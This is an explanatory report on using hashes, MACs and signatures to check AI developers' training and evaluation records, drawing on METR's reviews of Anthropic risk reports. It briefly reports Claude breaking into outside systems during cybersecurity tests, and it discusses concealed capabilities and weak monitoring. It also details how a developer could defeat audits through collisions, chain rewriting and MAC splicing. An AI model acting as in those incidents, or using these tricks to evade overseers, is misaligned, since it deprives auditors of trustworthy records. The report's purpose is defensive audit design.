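# Hashes, Shared-Key Codes and Digital Signatures for Checking AI Training and Evaluation Records

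## What an outside check of AI records has to establish

A hash value, a message authentication code and a digital signature are short strings of bits that a computer calculates from a file so that someone can check the file later. They differ in who can make them. Anyone can compute a hash value, or digest, because the method uses no secret. Making a message authentication code, or MAC, requires a secret key that the writer and the checker share. Making a digital signature requires a private key that only one party holds, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Banks, browsers and software publishers use all three.

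Companies that build large AI models keep records of how they trained and tested each model, and outsiders increasingly depend on those records. An independent evaluator reads them, or a summary of them, before judging whether a model is dangerous. A government may demand them under record-keeping laws. These readers did not observe the training or the tests themselves. Cryptography can help them check the records, though less than its reputation suggests, and how much it helps depends on what they want to establish.

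### Two kinds of record

In this report, a record is a file or log entry about a training run or an evaluation, treated as an exact string of bits.

Training a large model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, the weights, over many small steps, each of which uses a batch of data. The record of a run starts with a configuration: the size of the model, the version of the code, the random seed. Then come the data shards, which are the files into which engineers cut the training data, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the software saves at intervals. A step log tracks the model's error as training goes on, and a running total gives the compute used, in chip-hours or in arithmetic operations. One line from the step log of an invented run might look like this:

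```
{"run":"R17","step":180000,"shard":"web-0931","loss":1.87,"ckpt":"R17-180000","chip_hours":412600}
```

An evaluation record holds the test items, the transcripts of what the model did with them, the scores, and the exact version of the model. An invented entry:

```
{"eval":"pathogen-refusal-v3","item":217,"model":"R17-180000","transcript":"tr-88210.txt","score":0}
```

Suppose that item 217 asks for help with growing a dangerous pathogen, and that a score of 0 means the model gave that help. A developer might want to delete an entry with that score.

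The model name in the second entry refers to a checkpoint in the first, and a check has to follow such links. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, laid out the chain from raw data through training and evaluation to the model's answers to users. They wanted proof that each stage's inputs were the outputs of the stage before. They found methods for separate stages but no working system that joined them all.

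### The writer is the suspect

An outside check can involve a developer, an auditor, a regulator and a court. The developer trains the model and writes the record, and the auditor, who is independent of the developer, checks it. The regulator is the public body that acts on the result, perhaps by fining the developer or holding up a release. It may then have to convince a court, where the developer's lawyers will contest every file. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses only two parties for treaties between states: a Prover, which tries to show that it is keeping an agreement, and a Verifier, which weighs whatever information it can get. The developer is a Prover in that sense. The court makes the domestic case harder because convincing the auditor is not enough.

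Most advice on protecting records assumes that the organization keeping them is honest. For example, a hospital that logs who opened which patient's file worries that a thief or a nurse will alter the log to hide what they did. Its engineers restrict who can edit the log, copy it to a second machine and secure the keys. The hospital itself can still change the log, which is fine because these measures are meant to protect the hospital.

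In an outside check of AI records, the party under suspicion is the developer, which also writes the records. The developer controls the machines, runs the logging software, sets the clocks and holds its own keys. Without breaking any cryptography, it can change the entry for item 217 from 0 to 1 and recompute every digest and signature that depends on that entry, and the altered file will pass the same checks as the original. It can also keep two logs, or never log the run at all.

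An outside check treats the developer as a suspect without accusing it of anything, because passing can clear the developer only if the check would have caught dishonesty.

Once an auditor holds a digest of the March log, the developer cannot take the digest back, and a rewritten log will no longer match it. So what the developer hands over, when, and to whom matters at least as much as which algorithm it uses. Another remedy is to take some of the machinery out of the developer's control. Harack and colleagues propose special-purpose verification hardware inside data centres, and they think a few years of serious effort could make rules about AI computations in data centres verifiable.

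### Six questions

An outsider with a record on the desk may want to know any of these things:

1. Is this the same record as before? An auditor who saw a score of 0 in March wants to know whether the file that arrives in October is still that file.
2. Who vouches for it? If the record turns out to be wrong, the regulator has to show that the developer put its name to it, and that no contractor or auditor cooked it up.
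3. When did it exist? A pass mark that the developer chose after seeing the scores is worth little, however early the date in the file.
4. Did everyone see the same version? The developer could give the auditor one log and the regulator a cleaner one, each consistent within itself.
5. Is anything missing?
6. Is it true?

This report tests each tool in the following sections against the same six points, and no tool passes on all of them. Whether a tool passes can also depend on who needs the evidence. Evidence that the auditor could have produced alone may fully satisfy the auditor but be useless in court. Evidence is transferable if it convinces a third party as well as its first recipient, and a regulator that expects a dispute needs transferable evidence.

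Cryptography is most useful for establishing whether a record has changed, who produced it, and its date and version. Real checks of AI records have had difficulty establishing whether the records are complete and true.

Records can go missing without any bad intent. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. It reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Staff found that set in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first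 pass flagged 9.2 million of those for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as severe.

Even if every one of the original 141,000 files had carried a valid signature, the signatures would not have revealed the fourth incident. In that case the developer was searching its own systems with full access, whereas an outside auditor starts with whatever the developer chooses to send. It is also hard to prove that nothing is missing. A developer can prove that a test took place by producing its entry, but no entry proves that there were no other tests. Harack and colleagues list this greater burden of proof for negative claims among the main difficulties of verification.

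METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of AI automating research and found that Anthropic's summary of an internal survey had counted one missing response as a negative one. A signature on that summary would still have verified, because verification doesn't check whether the content is true. METR's bigger complaint was that the survey was too small and too loosely framed to provide much evidence about risk, even with the count corrected. It accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.

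In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because companies do not make structured, standard claims about safety that a check could cleanly confirm or refute. A check of the records could confirm or refute "Item 217 scored 0" but not "The risk is low", however carefully the underlying files are handled.

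### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models pose little danger of catastrophe. One section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, which roughly means that a model with important work and wide access pursues goals its developer never intended. The section's argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of the models. Much of this relies on test results and monitoring logs, which are both records in the sense above.

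METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on October 20, 2026. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They agreed to the review before Anthropic announced deeper access for independent evaluators, and they did not get that access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

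The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would have had no way to notice that it left them too optimistic about the monitoring.

The reviewers had less to go on than Anthropic because they read an account of the records, not the records themselves. They had to trust that the transcripts existed and contained what Anthropic described, that the monitoring figures were right, and that nobody had left out a test that went badly. If Anthropic had signed the internal report, the signature would have proved that the company endorsed its full text, but the reviewers would still have had to take all of those points on trust.

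Reviewers had better access in other cases. For a March 2026 review of a report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) received text missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. In November, for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but this time considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

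Giving an auditor better access does not let anyone else check the auditor's work. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, saying it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

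The committee, much like a court, can only take the auditor's word or do without it. Cryptography offers a partial solution called a commitment, which Balan and colleagues describe as a value that a company can publish now to fix the contents of a hidden file, and open to a regulator later. If Anthropic published a commitment to the unredacted report, a future committee could confirm that the report it eventually received was the one Anthropic had committed to, but it would still need a way to make Anthropic hand the report over.

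### Bits, keys and encodings

All of these tools operate on bit strings, which are sequences of 0s and 1s. A computer stores plain English text as one byte, or eight bits, per character, so the character "1" becomes 00110001. A hash function processes the few bits that store the score for item 217 in the same way as all the other bits in the record.

A key is also a bit string, commonly 128 or 256 bits long, that a method takes as an extra input. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the method and lacks only the key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, which is far too many to try. Two parties hold the shared key of a MAC, and one party holds the private key of a signature scheme. The holders must keep these keys secret, but public keys and signatures can go to anyone. In this setting the developer holds the secret key, so the key protects the developer's records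 against everyone except the developer.

Because the tools see only bits, two people who agree on every fact in a record can still get a failed check. Here is the same information twice, in JSON, a common text format for data:

```
{"step":180000,"loss":1.87}
{"loss": 1.870, "step": 180000}
```

Software that reads JSON will extract the same two facts from both lines, but the first line is 216 bits long and the second is 248, so their digests will differ. If this mismatch came up during an audit, the developer might explain that its export tool reorders the fields. That may well be true, but a developer that had edited the log could give the same explanation.

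The opposite fault, in which two different records produce the same bytes, is worse. If a logging system joins its fields without a separator, run 1, item 217 and run 12, item 17 both become "1217". A developer could vouch for a result as belonging to the first and later present it as belonging to the second, and every digest, tag (the short value that a MAC produces) and signature would still match.

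A canonical encoding, a fixed rule E that turns each record into bits, corrects both faults. Any machine that applies E to the same record must get the same string, and E(x) = E(y) must hold only when x and y are the same record. For JSON, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published in 2020, sorts the field names, strips the spaces and prints each number in one standard form. But it treats numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which represent every whole number exactly only up to 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15. The operation count of a large training run can pass 10^25, so two different counts may get the same encoding. Storing such counts as text avoids the problem.

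Keeping the original bytes and never re-encoding them is often easiest, and it works well for logs and transcripts. Checkpoints are harder because the software may split the same weights into 64 files or 128, depending on how many machines save them, so the parties also have to agree on a file layout. They should do this in writing before the developer hands over its first digest, because a developer that chooses the rule after a mismatch can pick one that makes the files match.

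## What a hash value proves about a record

Once the developer and the auditor agree on how to encode a record as bits, the auditor can keep a short string in place of the whole file. A cryptographic hash function H takes a bit string of any length and returns a digest of fixed length, and the same bits always give the same digest. SHA-256, a US federal standard and probably the most widely used hash function, returns 256 bits (32 bytes) for both a one-line log entry and a two-terabyte checkpoint. The digest is usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters.

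Here are the SHA-256 digests of the single characters "0" and "1", the two scores that item 217 might receive:

```
"0"  5feceb66ffc86f38d952786c6d696c79c2dbc239dd4e91b46729d73a27fb57e9
"1"  6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b
```

The two inputs differ in one bit, but their digests have no visible relation. SHA-256 pads the input, cuts it into 512-bit blocks, and mixes each block into a 256-bit internal state over 64 steps. The state after the last block is the digest.

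There are infinitely many possible files but only 2^256 digests, so some different files must have the same digest. A hash function is secure if nobody can find two files with the same digest.

### Preimages, second preimages and collisions

Cryptographers separate three properties, according to what the attacker has at the start.

| Property | The attacker starts with | The attacker has to find | Work for SHA-256 |
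|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | a digest d | any x with H(x) = d | about 2^256 hashes |
| Second-preimage resistance | a record x | a different x′ with H(x′) = H(x) | about 2^256, less for very long files but still above 2^200 |
| Collision resistance | nothing | any two different records with the same digest | about 2^128 |

Finding a collision takes so much less work because the attacker doesn't care which two records match. Someone who hashes q records has q(q − 1)/2 pairs to compare, and each pair matches with probability 2^-256. At q = 2^128 there are about 2^255 pairs, so a match becomes likely. The same arithmetic makes a shared birthday likely in a room of 23 people. The work is still infeasible, since a machine computing 10^21 digests a second would need about eleven billion years.

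The hash property that matters depends on who wrote the record. A nurse who wants to change one line of the hospital's log faces a second-preimage problem, because the log and its digest already exist and the nurse must find a different log with the same digest.

The developer has an easier task because it writes the log and needs only a collision. Before handing anything over, it can prepare one version in which item 217 scores 0 and another in which it scores 1. It can then vary harmless details in both, such as the wording of a comment or the bits of an embedded image, until the two digests match. If each log has 128 places that each allow two harmless variants, the developer has 2^128 versions of each to try. It gives the auditor the shared digest and later produces whichever log suits it. A function that has lost its collision resistance is therefore useless for checking a developer's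 own records, even if finding a second preimage is still infeasible.

### What the auditor can conclude from a match

Suppose the auditor receives a log in October, hashes it, and gets the digest d that the developer handed over in March. The reasoning from there goes like this:

1. The auditor computed the October digest independently, from the file itself, and got d.
2. Nobody can find two different records with the same digest.
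3. So the October file is, bit for bit, whatever someone hashed to get d.
4. The auditor has held d since March.
5. So the developer had settled every bit of this file by March.

The mathematics provides only step 3: a digest proves that this record is identical to the one somebody hashed. The rest depends on the auditor's files.

If the digest arrives in October together with the log, step 4 fails, and step 5 fails as a result, because the developer could have altered the log before hashing it. The digest therefore can't show whether the developer changed the log. It can still reveal a damaged download, or tampering by someone who could change the file but not the digest, which is why software publishers post digests beside their downloads.

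Step 5 also proves less than it seems to. The developer may have made up the whole log in March and then hashed it. Or it may have handed over two digests in March, one for each version of the log, without saying which was which. This second method works without a collision if the auditor accepts digests without writing down which record each one belongs to.

In court, the judge does not know when d arrived, as the auditor does, so the developer can claim that the auditor made up a file and hashed it. To rebut this, the auditor needs an independent timestamp or a mark that only the developer could have made.

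Of the six questions from the start, an auditor who already holds a digest can answer whether the record is the same as before. If the auditor and the regulator each hold a digest, they can also compare the 64 characters over the telephone to check whether the developer gave them the same version. A digest doesn't show who made the record, or whether anything in it is missing or false.

### Twelve election winners with one digest

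On November 30, 2007, almost a year before the election, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the winner. They kept the name secret to avoid influencing voters, but published a 128-bit digest of the document that contained it, computed with MD5, an older hash function. By the reasoning above, the digest should have committed them to one name.

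Further down the same page, they admitted that they had made twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner and all with the published digest. They showed ten, including those naming Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton, and held back two so that readers could try to reconstruct them.

Xiaoyun Wang and co-authors had found MD5 collisions in 2004, but only between random-looking strings. Other researchers built meaningful documents around such strings, but anyone who looked closely at one document could work out its twin. Stevens and colleagues used a stronger method, the chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker starts with any two files and computes random-looking blocks to add to each. A birthday search first brings the difference between the two internal states of MD5 into a form that further blocks can cancel. Once those blocks have made the states equal, both files continue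 with the same bytes, so they end with the same digest. In the PDFs, the added blocks were inside a hidden image.

To get from two files to twelve, they used John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno's idea of merging the files in pairs and then merging the pairs. Each merge takes one collision and leaves one fewer separate state, so twelve files took eleven collisions. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation 3 and one ordinary PC. An earlier version of the method had taken months on thousands of PCs. They had originally stopped at eight files, but after the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize was announced they added four more, including Al Gore's. This took four more collisions, and they kept all the earlier ones.

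A developer could do the same with refusal rates instead of candidates. If it has to lodge a digest of its evaluation report on model R17 before an outside laboratory repeats the tests, it can write twelve reports, with refusal rates from 88% to 99%, modify them until they all have the same MD5 digest, and lodge that digest. When the laboratory measures 93%, the developer reveals the report with that figure and appears both honest and competent.

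Inspecting the file would not help the auditor, because each PDF contained only one name, even in its raw bits, and nothing in it revealed the other eleven. Demanding a signature would not help either, because a signature is normally computed from the digest. Stevens and colleagues made one signature that was valid for all twelve files.

Simpson (2007), in a cryptography mailing list thread titled *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president*, called the demonstration a parlor trick that exposed a weakness in the PDF format, not in MD5. De Weger (2007) replied in the same thread that any format with room for a few random blocks would have worked, and that the team had already hidden collisions in website certificates and Windows programs. Simpson's better objection was that no reputable certifier would certify such a file, least of all one that somebody else had made. De Weger conceded that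 finding a certifier who would was an "if" and left readers to judge how big it was. For AI records it is a small one, because the developer always makes the files and the auditor's job is to receive them.

### MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 today

Nobody should accept an MD5 or SHA-1 digest from a developer, because collisions have been found for both. SHA-1 replaced MD5 in many products and took longer to break. Cimpanu's *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger* dates the theoretical break of SHA-1 to 2005, the first real collision to 2017 and a chosen-prefix attack to 2019.

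SHA-256 remains unbroken, but cryptographers have made more progress toward breaking it this year than in the previous twelve. They measure progress by attacking versions with fewer than the full 64 steps. The record for collisions had stayed at 31 steps until *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented an attack on 38. That attack takes about 2^104 operations, well below the 2^128 of a plain birthday search but far beyond any computer. The paper's 36-step attack takes about 2^58 operations, which is within practical reach. Its method does not work on SHA-256 at 39 steps. The best attack is still 26 steps short of the full function, which is a comfortable margin, though it shrank by seven steps within months.

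Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, reported that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and there is no public confirmation that SHA-256 is safe from them. The statement named no algorithm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that the US government had not named one either, and that nobody had explained whether the findings break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

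There are hints that SHA-256 is still secure. The companies said that the findings do not affect the new US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. One of those standards, a signature scheme named SLH-DSA, can run on SHA-256, so it would have been affected if SHA-256 were badly broken. This is less reassuring than it seems, because SLH-DSA was designed so that collisions alone would not break it, and collisions are what a dishonest developer wants. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, argued in July that language models were no danger to symmetric cryptography, which includes hash functions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had improved an attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of the cipher AES-128 but had found nothing against the full cipher. That evidence concerns a cipher rather than a hash function, and it predates the December announcement.

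A developer can add a safety margin to records that may have to stay reliable for a decade. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, requires SHA-384 or SHA-512 for national security systems and does not list SHA-256 for general use. Stern (2026) presented the same list in March and expected no major revisions to it. A plain collision search takes 2^192 hashes for SHA-384 and 2^256 for SHA-512, and their digests are only 16 and 32 bytes longer than SHA-256's. A developer can also hand over a second digest from an unrelated function such as SHA3-256. A cheat would then need one pair of files that collides under both functions. The worked figures below use SHA-256.

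### Fixing a score without revealing it

A bare digest is a poor commitment when the hidden content is easy to guess. Suppose R17 scored 91.4 on a test marked from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1, and the developer publishes the digest of "91.4". Anyone can recover the score by hashing all 1,001 possible scores and finding the one that matches. Preimage resistance doesn't prevent this, because it only protects inputs that are hard to guess.

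But there are only 1,001 possible scores. Anyone can hash all of them, from "0.0" to "100.0", and see which digest matches. A laptop does this in about a millisecond. Preimage resistance protects only inputs that are hard to guess. Hashing the whole report instead of just the score doesn't hide the score if the reader knows the template and can fill in all 1,001 versions.

The developer can fix this by adding random bits, called a salt, before hashing. The notation r ‖ x means r and x joined end to end, and E is the agreed encoding of records.

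1. The developer draws a salt r of 256 random bits and keeps it secret.
2. It hands over the commitment c = H(r ‖ E(x)), where x is the record.
3. To open the commitment later, it reveals r and x, and the auditor recomputes c.

Before the opening, someone who suspects "91.4" can't test the guess without also guessing r, which has 2^256 possible values. Strictly, this requires a little more than preimage resistance, because the digest must reveal nothing about x when r is random. Cryptographers assume SHA-256 has this property. After the hand-over, the developer can't switch to a different record without finding a collision. The salt always fills exactly the first 256 bits, so two openings with different records would be two different inputs with the same digest. A developer can commit to a test plan in the same way before running the tests.

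The salt has to stay secret until the commitment is opened, unlike the salts for hashed passwords, which websites store unencrypted beside each digest. Every record needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one would let readers check guesses about all the other records. Without its salt, a commitment cannot be opened, and a developer with a bad score might lose the salt on purpose. The audit rules should therefore treat an unopened commitment as a failed test.

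A salt would also have made the twelve-PDF trick easier to conceal. If the developer used MD5 and placed a long salt after the record, the collision blocks could pass as the salt, which is expected to look random. There would then be no hidden image to explain.

### One digest for a whole log

A training run adds entries to its log for months. A hash chain lets a single digest cover them all, which is less clumsy than a separate digest for each entry. Let e1, e2 and so on be the entries, and let L0 be a string of 256 zeros.

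```
L1 = H(L0 ‖ e1)
L2 = H(L1 ‖ e2)
...
Ln = H(Ln-1 ‖ en)
```

The last value, Ln, is the head of the chain. If the developer later changes e2, L2 changes, and because L2 is an input to L3, so does every later value, including the head. An auditor who holds the old head and recomputes the chain from the altered log will see that the new head doesn't match.

Two different logs can reach the same head only if the developer has found a collision in H or solved a preimage problem. Comparing the logs backwards from the end shows why. If they are equally long, there is a last place where the inputs to H differ, and the outputs there agree, so the two inputs form a collision. If one log is longer, the comparison either finds a collision or reaches the start of the shorter log. In the latter case, some input in the longer log hashes to 256 zeros, and finding such an input is a preimage problem.

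In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) builds audit records for AI in medicine and finance on a chain like this one, with a signature on every entry. Kao proves that an attacker without the signing key cannot produce valid evidence for an event that the system never processed, and infers that valid evidence "can only originate from honest executions". The inference is sound against outsiders, but a developer under audit holds the signing key and runs the software, so it can feed in an event that never happened and get valid evidence for it.

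Chains are awkward when the auditor wants only one entry. To check item 217 against the head, the auditor has to recompute every link after it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing in pairs. For eight entries, e0 to e7, it looks like this:

```
leaves    h0 = H(0 ‖ e0)   ...   h7 = H(0 ‖ e7)
pairs     h01 = H(1 ‖ h0 ‖ h1)   h23   h45   h67
fours     h0123 = H(1 ‖ h01 ‖ h23)   h4567
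root      R = H(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567)
```

The leading 0 or 1 is a marker byte that distinguishes log entries from inner nodes, so the developer can't pass off two joined digests as a log entry.

Suppose the auditor holds R and asks for e5. The developer sends e5 with an inclusion proof, which consists of the digests h4, h67 and h0123. The auditor hashes e5 to get h5, combines it with h4 to get h45, combines that with h67 to get h4567, and combines that with h0123 to get a root, which should equal R. To substitute a different e5, the developer would need a collision somewhere along this path. The left-right order of the digests at each level also fixes the entry's place in the log.

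Doubling the number of entries adds one digest to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof contains 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and the auditor computes 21 hashes. The digests of all the entries would fill 32 megabytes. For the roughly 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's widened search, a proof would contain at most 29 digests, or 928 bytes.

Every inclusion proof contains the digest of a neighbouring entry. If that entry is a short line containing a score, the auditor can guess its content, just as with the 1,001 scores, so the developer should salt each leaf. An inclusion proof covers only what the developer put into the tree, so it could not have revealed the transcripts that Anthropic's first scan missed.

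Merkle trees are about to become more common. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting one common type of public key for certificate authorities in March 2027. It also announced that Chrome will support website certificates built on Merkle trees, so Google evidently still trusts hash functions.

### Rewriting a log from any point

These formulas use nothing secret, so anyone who holds the whole log can change any entry and recompute every link from there to the head. For a million entries, this takes about a second on a laptop. The new chain passes every internal test because it is the same chain that properly working software would have produced if the altered entry had been the true one. A Merkle tree is even quicker to alter. After changing one entry in a log of 2^20, the operator recomputes only 21 hashes, including the root.

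Whether a hash-chained log is tamper-evident, as vendors often claim, depends on who might tamper with it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that decides which actions an AI agent may take and records each decision in a SHA-256 chain. Kodathala assumes that the agent may be untrustworthy but trusts the machine that keeps the log. Kodathala concedes that someone with enough privileges could rewrite the entire database, and that this would be detectable only if an outside party held the head of the chain. A developer whose records are being audited already has those privileges.

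The same gateway also handles people's requests to have their data deleted, which are a lawful reason to alter a log. It clears the encrypted content but keeps the row, so the chain still verifies and the gap is visible. AI developers whose transcripts contain users' conversations will need something similar, and an auditor who finds such a gap should ask who requested the deletion.

The auditor's copy of the head limits how much of the log the developer can rewrite. If the auditor holds L500000, the developer can't change any of the first 500,000 entries without finding a collision, though it can still change everything after them. A developer that sends the head every evening can rewrite at most one day of the log. If it sends the head only when the run ends, it has months to rewrite the log, and the rewritten chain will pass the same checks as an honest one.

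## What CBC-MAC proves when two parties share the key

Anyone can rewrite a hash chain because computing it takes no secret. A MAC uses a secret key, K, which the developer and the auditor share. The developer sends a tag with each record, and the auditor recomputes the tag with K and compares the two. An intruder who changes the record in transit can't compute the new tag without K.

CBC-MAC, the best-known method, builds the tag from a block cipher. It was a US and international standard that banks relied on heavily for years before anyone proved it was secure.

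### What counts as a forgery

Bhaumik, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *The Committing Security of MACs with Applications to Generic Composition*, define a MAC as a pair of algorithms. The tagging algorithm takes a key and a record and returns a tag. The verification algorithm takes a key, a record and a tag and returns 1 if the tag is valid and 0 if it isn't. Every tag the tagging algorithm makes must pass verification under the same key.

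Cryptographers define the security of a MAC with a game. An attacker who lacks the key chooses records, one after another, and receives the correct tag for each. The attacker wins by producing a valid tag for any record they did not submit, even a meaningless one. If no feasible attacker has a real chance of winning, the MAC is unforgeable under chosen messages.

It is reasonable to assume that the attacker can choose the records, because outsiders write much of what an AI developer records. A contractor who supplies test items, or a user whose conversation ends up in a transcript, chooses part of the text that the developer tags.

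An attacker can always guess a tag at random, and a guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds with probability 2^-128. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2005), the US standard for a later method called CMAC, advises tags of at least 64 bits for most uses and a limit on failed attempts per key.

In this game the attacker never gets the key. In an outside check of AI records, the main suspect has it from the start.

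### Chaining a block cipher

A block cipher E_K turns a block of fixed length, 128 bits for AES, into another block of the same length. The operation is reversible, so anyone with K can also run the decryption function D_K, which undoes E_K. CBC-MAC cuts the record into blocks m1 to mn and feeds them through the cipher in order, mixing each block with the previous output:

```
c0  = 0
ci  = E_K(c(i-1) XOR mi)     for i = 1, 2, ..., n
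tag = cn
```

XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. XORing with the same string twice gives back the original.

This toy version of CBC-MAC uses two-digit numbers. The cipher is E(x) = 7x + 13, keeping only the last two digits, and addition mod 100 replaces XOR. The numbers 7 and 13 are the key. The record has three blocks: test suite 20, refusal rate 45%, and random seed 31.

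```
c1 = E(0 + 20)  = 153  ->  53
c2 = E(53 + 45) = E(98) = 699  ->  99
c3 = E(99 + 31) = E(30) = 223  ->  23
```

The tag is 23. This cipher is insecure because a few known inputs and outputs reveal the key, but the chaining works the same way as it does with AES.

Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway (2000), in *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code*, proved that CBC-MAC is secure if its cipher is, provided that all records under one key have the same length. Suppose that an attacker sees the tags of q records, each m blocks long, and that a block has ℓ bits. Then:

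```
chance of a forgery  ≤  ε + (2q²m² + 1) / 2^ℓ
```

Here ε, which is negligible for a good cipher, measures how well anyone with similar computing time and qm cipher outputs could tell the cipher from a random reversible function. The other term comes from the same birthday calculation used for hash collisions. As long as no two inputs to the cipher coincide by accident, each tag looks like a fresh random string. The inputs number about qm, so there are about q²m²/2 pairs that might coincide. The bound holds when qm is at most 2^((ℓ+1)/2).

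With AES, the second term is about 7 × 10^-15 for a billion records (2^30) of 16 kilobytes each. The roughly 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's widened search would give a smaller value if they were all padded to 16 kilobytes.

Older ciphers with 64-bit blocks, such as DES, can safely tag far fewer records. Joux, Poupard and Stern point out in *New attacks against standardized MACs* that two records are likely to share a tag after about 2^32 records, or 4.3 billion. With AES it takes about 2^64. An attacker who finds two records with the same tag can add the same blocks to the end of both, ask for the tag of one, and use it for the other. Anthropic's search would have reached 4.3 billion records at nine tagged entries per transcript.

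### Splicing two logs together

Transcripts and training logs vary in length, so the proof does not cover them, and plain CBC-MAC is insecure for them. Black and Rogaway show in *CBC MACs for Arbitrary-Length Messages* that if the one-block record X has tag T, then the two-block record X ‖ (X XOR T) also has tag T. An attacker who has seen X and T can therefore forge the longer record and its tag without the key.

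The same trick joins longer records. Suppose the developer in the toy example also tags the two-block record (11, 60):

```
c1 = E(0 + 11)  =  90
c2 = E(90 + 60) = E(50) = 363  ->  63
```

An attacker who has seen both records and their tags, 23 and 63, can construct the five-block record (20, 45, 31, 88, 60). The fourth block is 11 − 23, which is 88 mod 100. The running value before that block is 23, and adding 88 gives 11 mod 100, the same input that started the second record. The rest of the calculation is therefore the same as for the second record and ends at 63. The attacker now has a valid tag for a record that the developer never tagged. The block where the two records join is garbled, so the forgery is hardest to notice where a random-looking value belongs.

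Adding the number of blocks at the end of each record does not fix the problem. Bellare and colleagues forged a tag under that scheme after requesting the tags of only three other records. Putting the length at the front works, but it is awkward for a training log because the software would have to know before the run starts how many entries it will produce.

CMAC avoids the problem by changing only how CBC-MAC handles the last block. It encrypts a block of zeros and derives two secret masks from the result, essentially by doubling it once to get K1 and again to get K2. If the last block is full, CMAC XORs it with K1. If it is short, CMAC pads it with a 1 and then zeros, and XORs it with K2.

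In the toy example, E(0) = 13, so K1 is 26. The last step for the first record becomes E(99 + 31 + 26) = E(56), which gives a tag of 5. If the record continued past its third block, the chain value after that block would still be 23, but the attacker now sees only the 5 and can't calculate the block needed for the splice.

CMAC descends from a design by Black and Rogaway, who proved that design secure for records of any length. Dworkin recommends tagging at most 2^48 records with one AES key, which keeps the chance of an accidental match below one in a billion.

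### What the two key-holders learn

When a developer and an auditor share a CMAC key and the auditor receives a log with a valid tag, the auditor can conclude that someone with the key tagged exactly this log. If the auditor didn't tag it, the developer did, unless someone stole the key. Without the key, the cloud company that stores the logs, a courier or a contractor cannot alter a record or invent one and give it a valid tag.

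An outsider can still deliver an old record. Dworkin warns that whoever presents a record and its tag may not be the party that made them. An outsider could replace this week's result for item 217 with last week's result and tag, and the tag would pass. An outsider could also send the auditor a message that the auditor had tagged earlier. Each record should therefore name its sender and carry a sequence number. The numbers also let the auditor notice if an outsider has removed a record, but a developer can still leave one out by numbering the others without a gap.

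CBC-MAC gives good protection to a developer and an auditor who trust each other, and it takes very little computation. The auditor can also use it to confirm that the developer vouches for the record, but can't prove this to anyone else.

### Why the tag is no evidence in court

Suppose that the developer denies having written a damaging log, and the auditor shows a court the log with its valid tag. The tag does not help the court decide between them, for these reasons:

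1. The tag depends only on the log and the key.
2. The auditor has the key.
3. So the auditor could have made up the log and computed the tag alone, and the tag would match the developer's bit for bit.
4. So the court would see the same log and the same tag whether the developer wrote the log or the auditor did.
5. Evidence that would look the same in both cases can't favor either.

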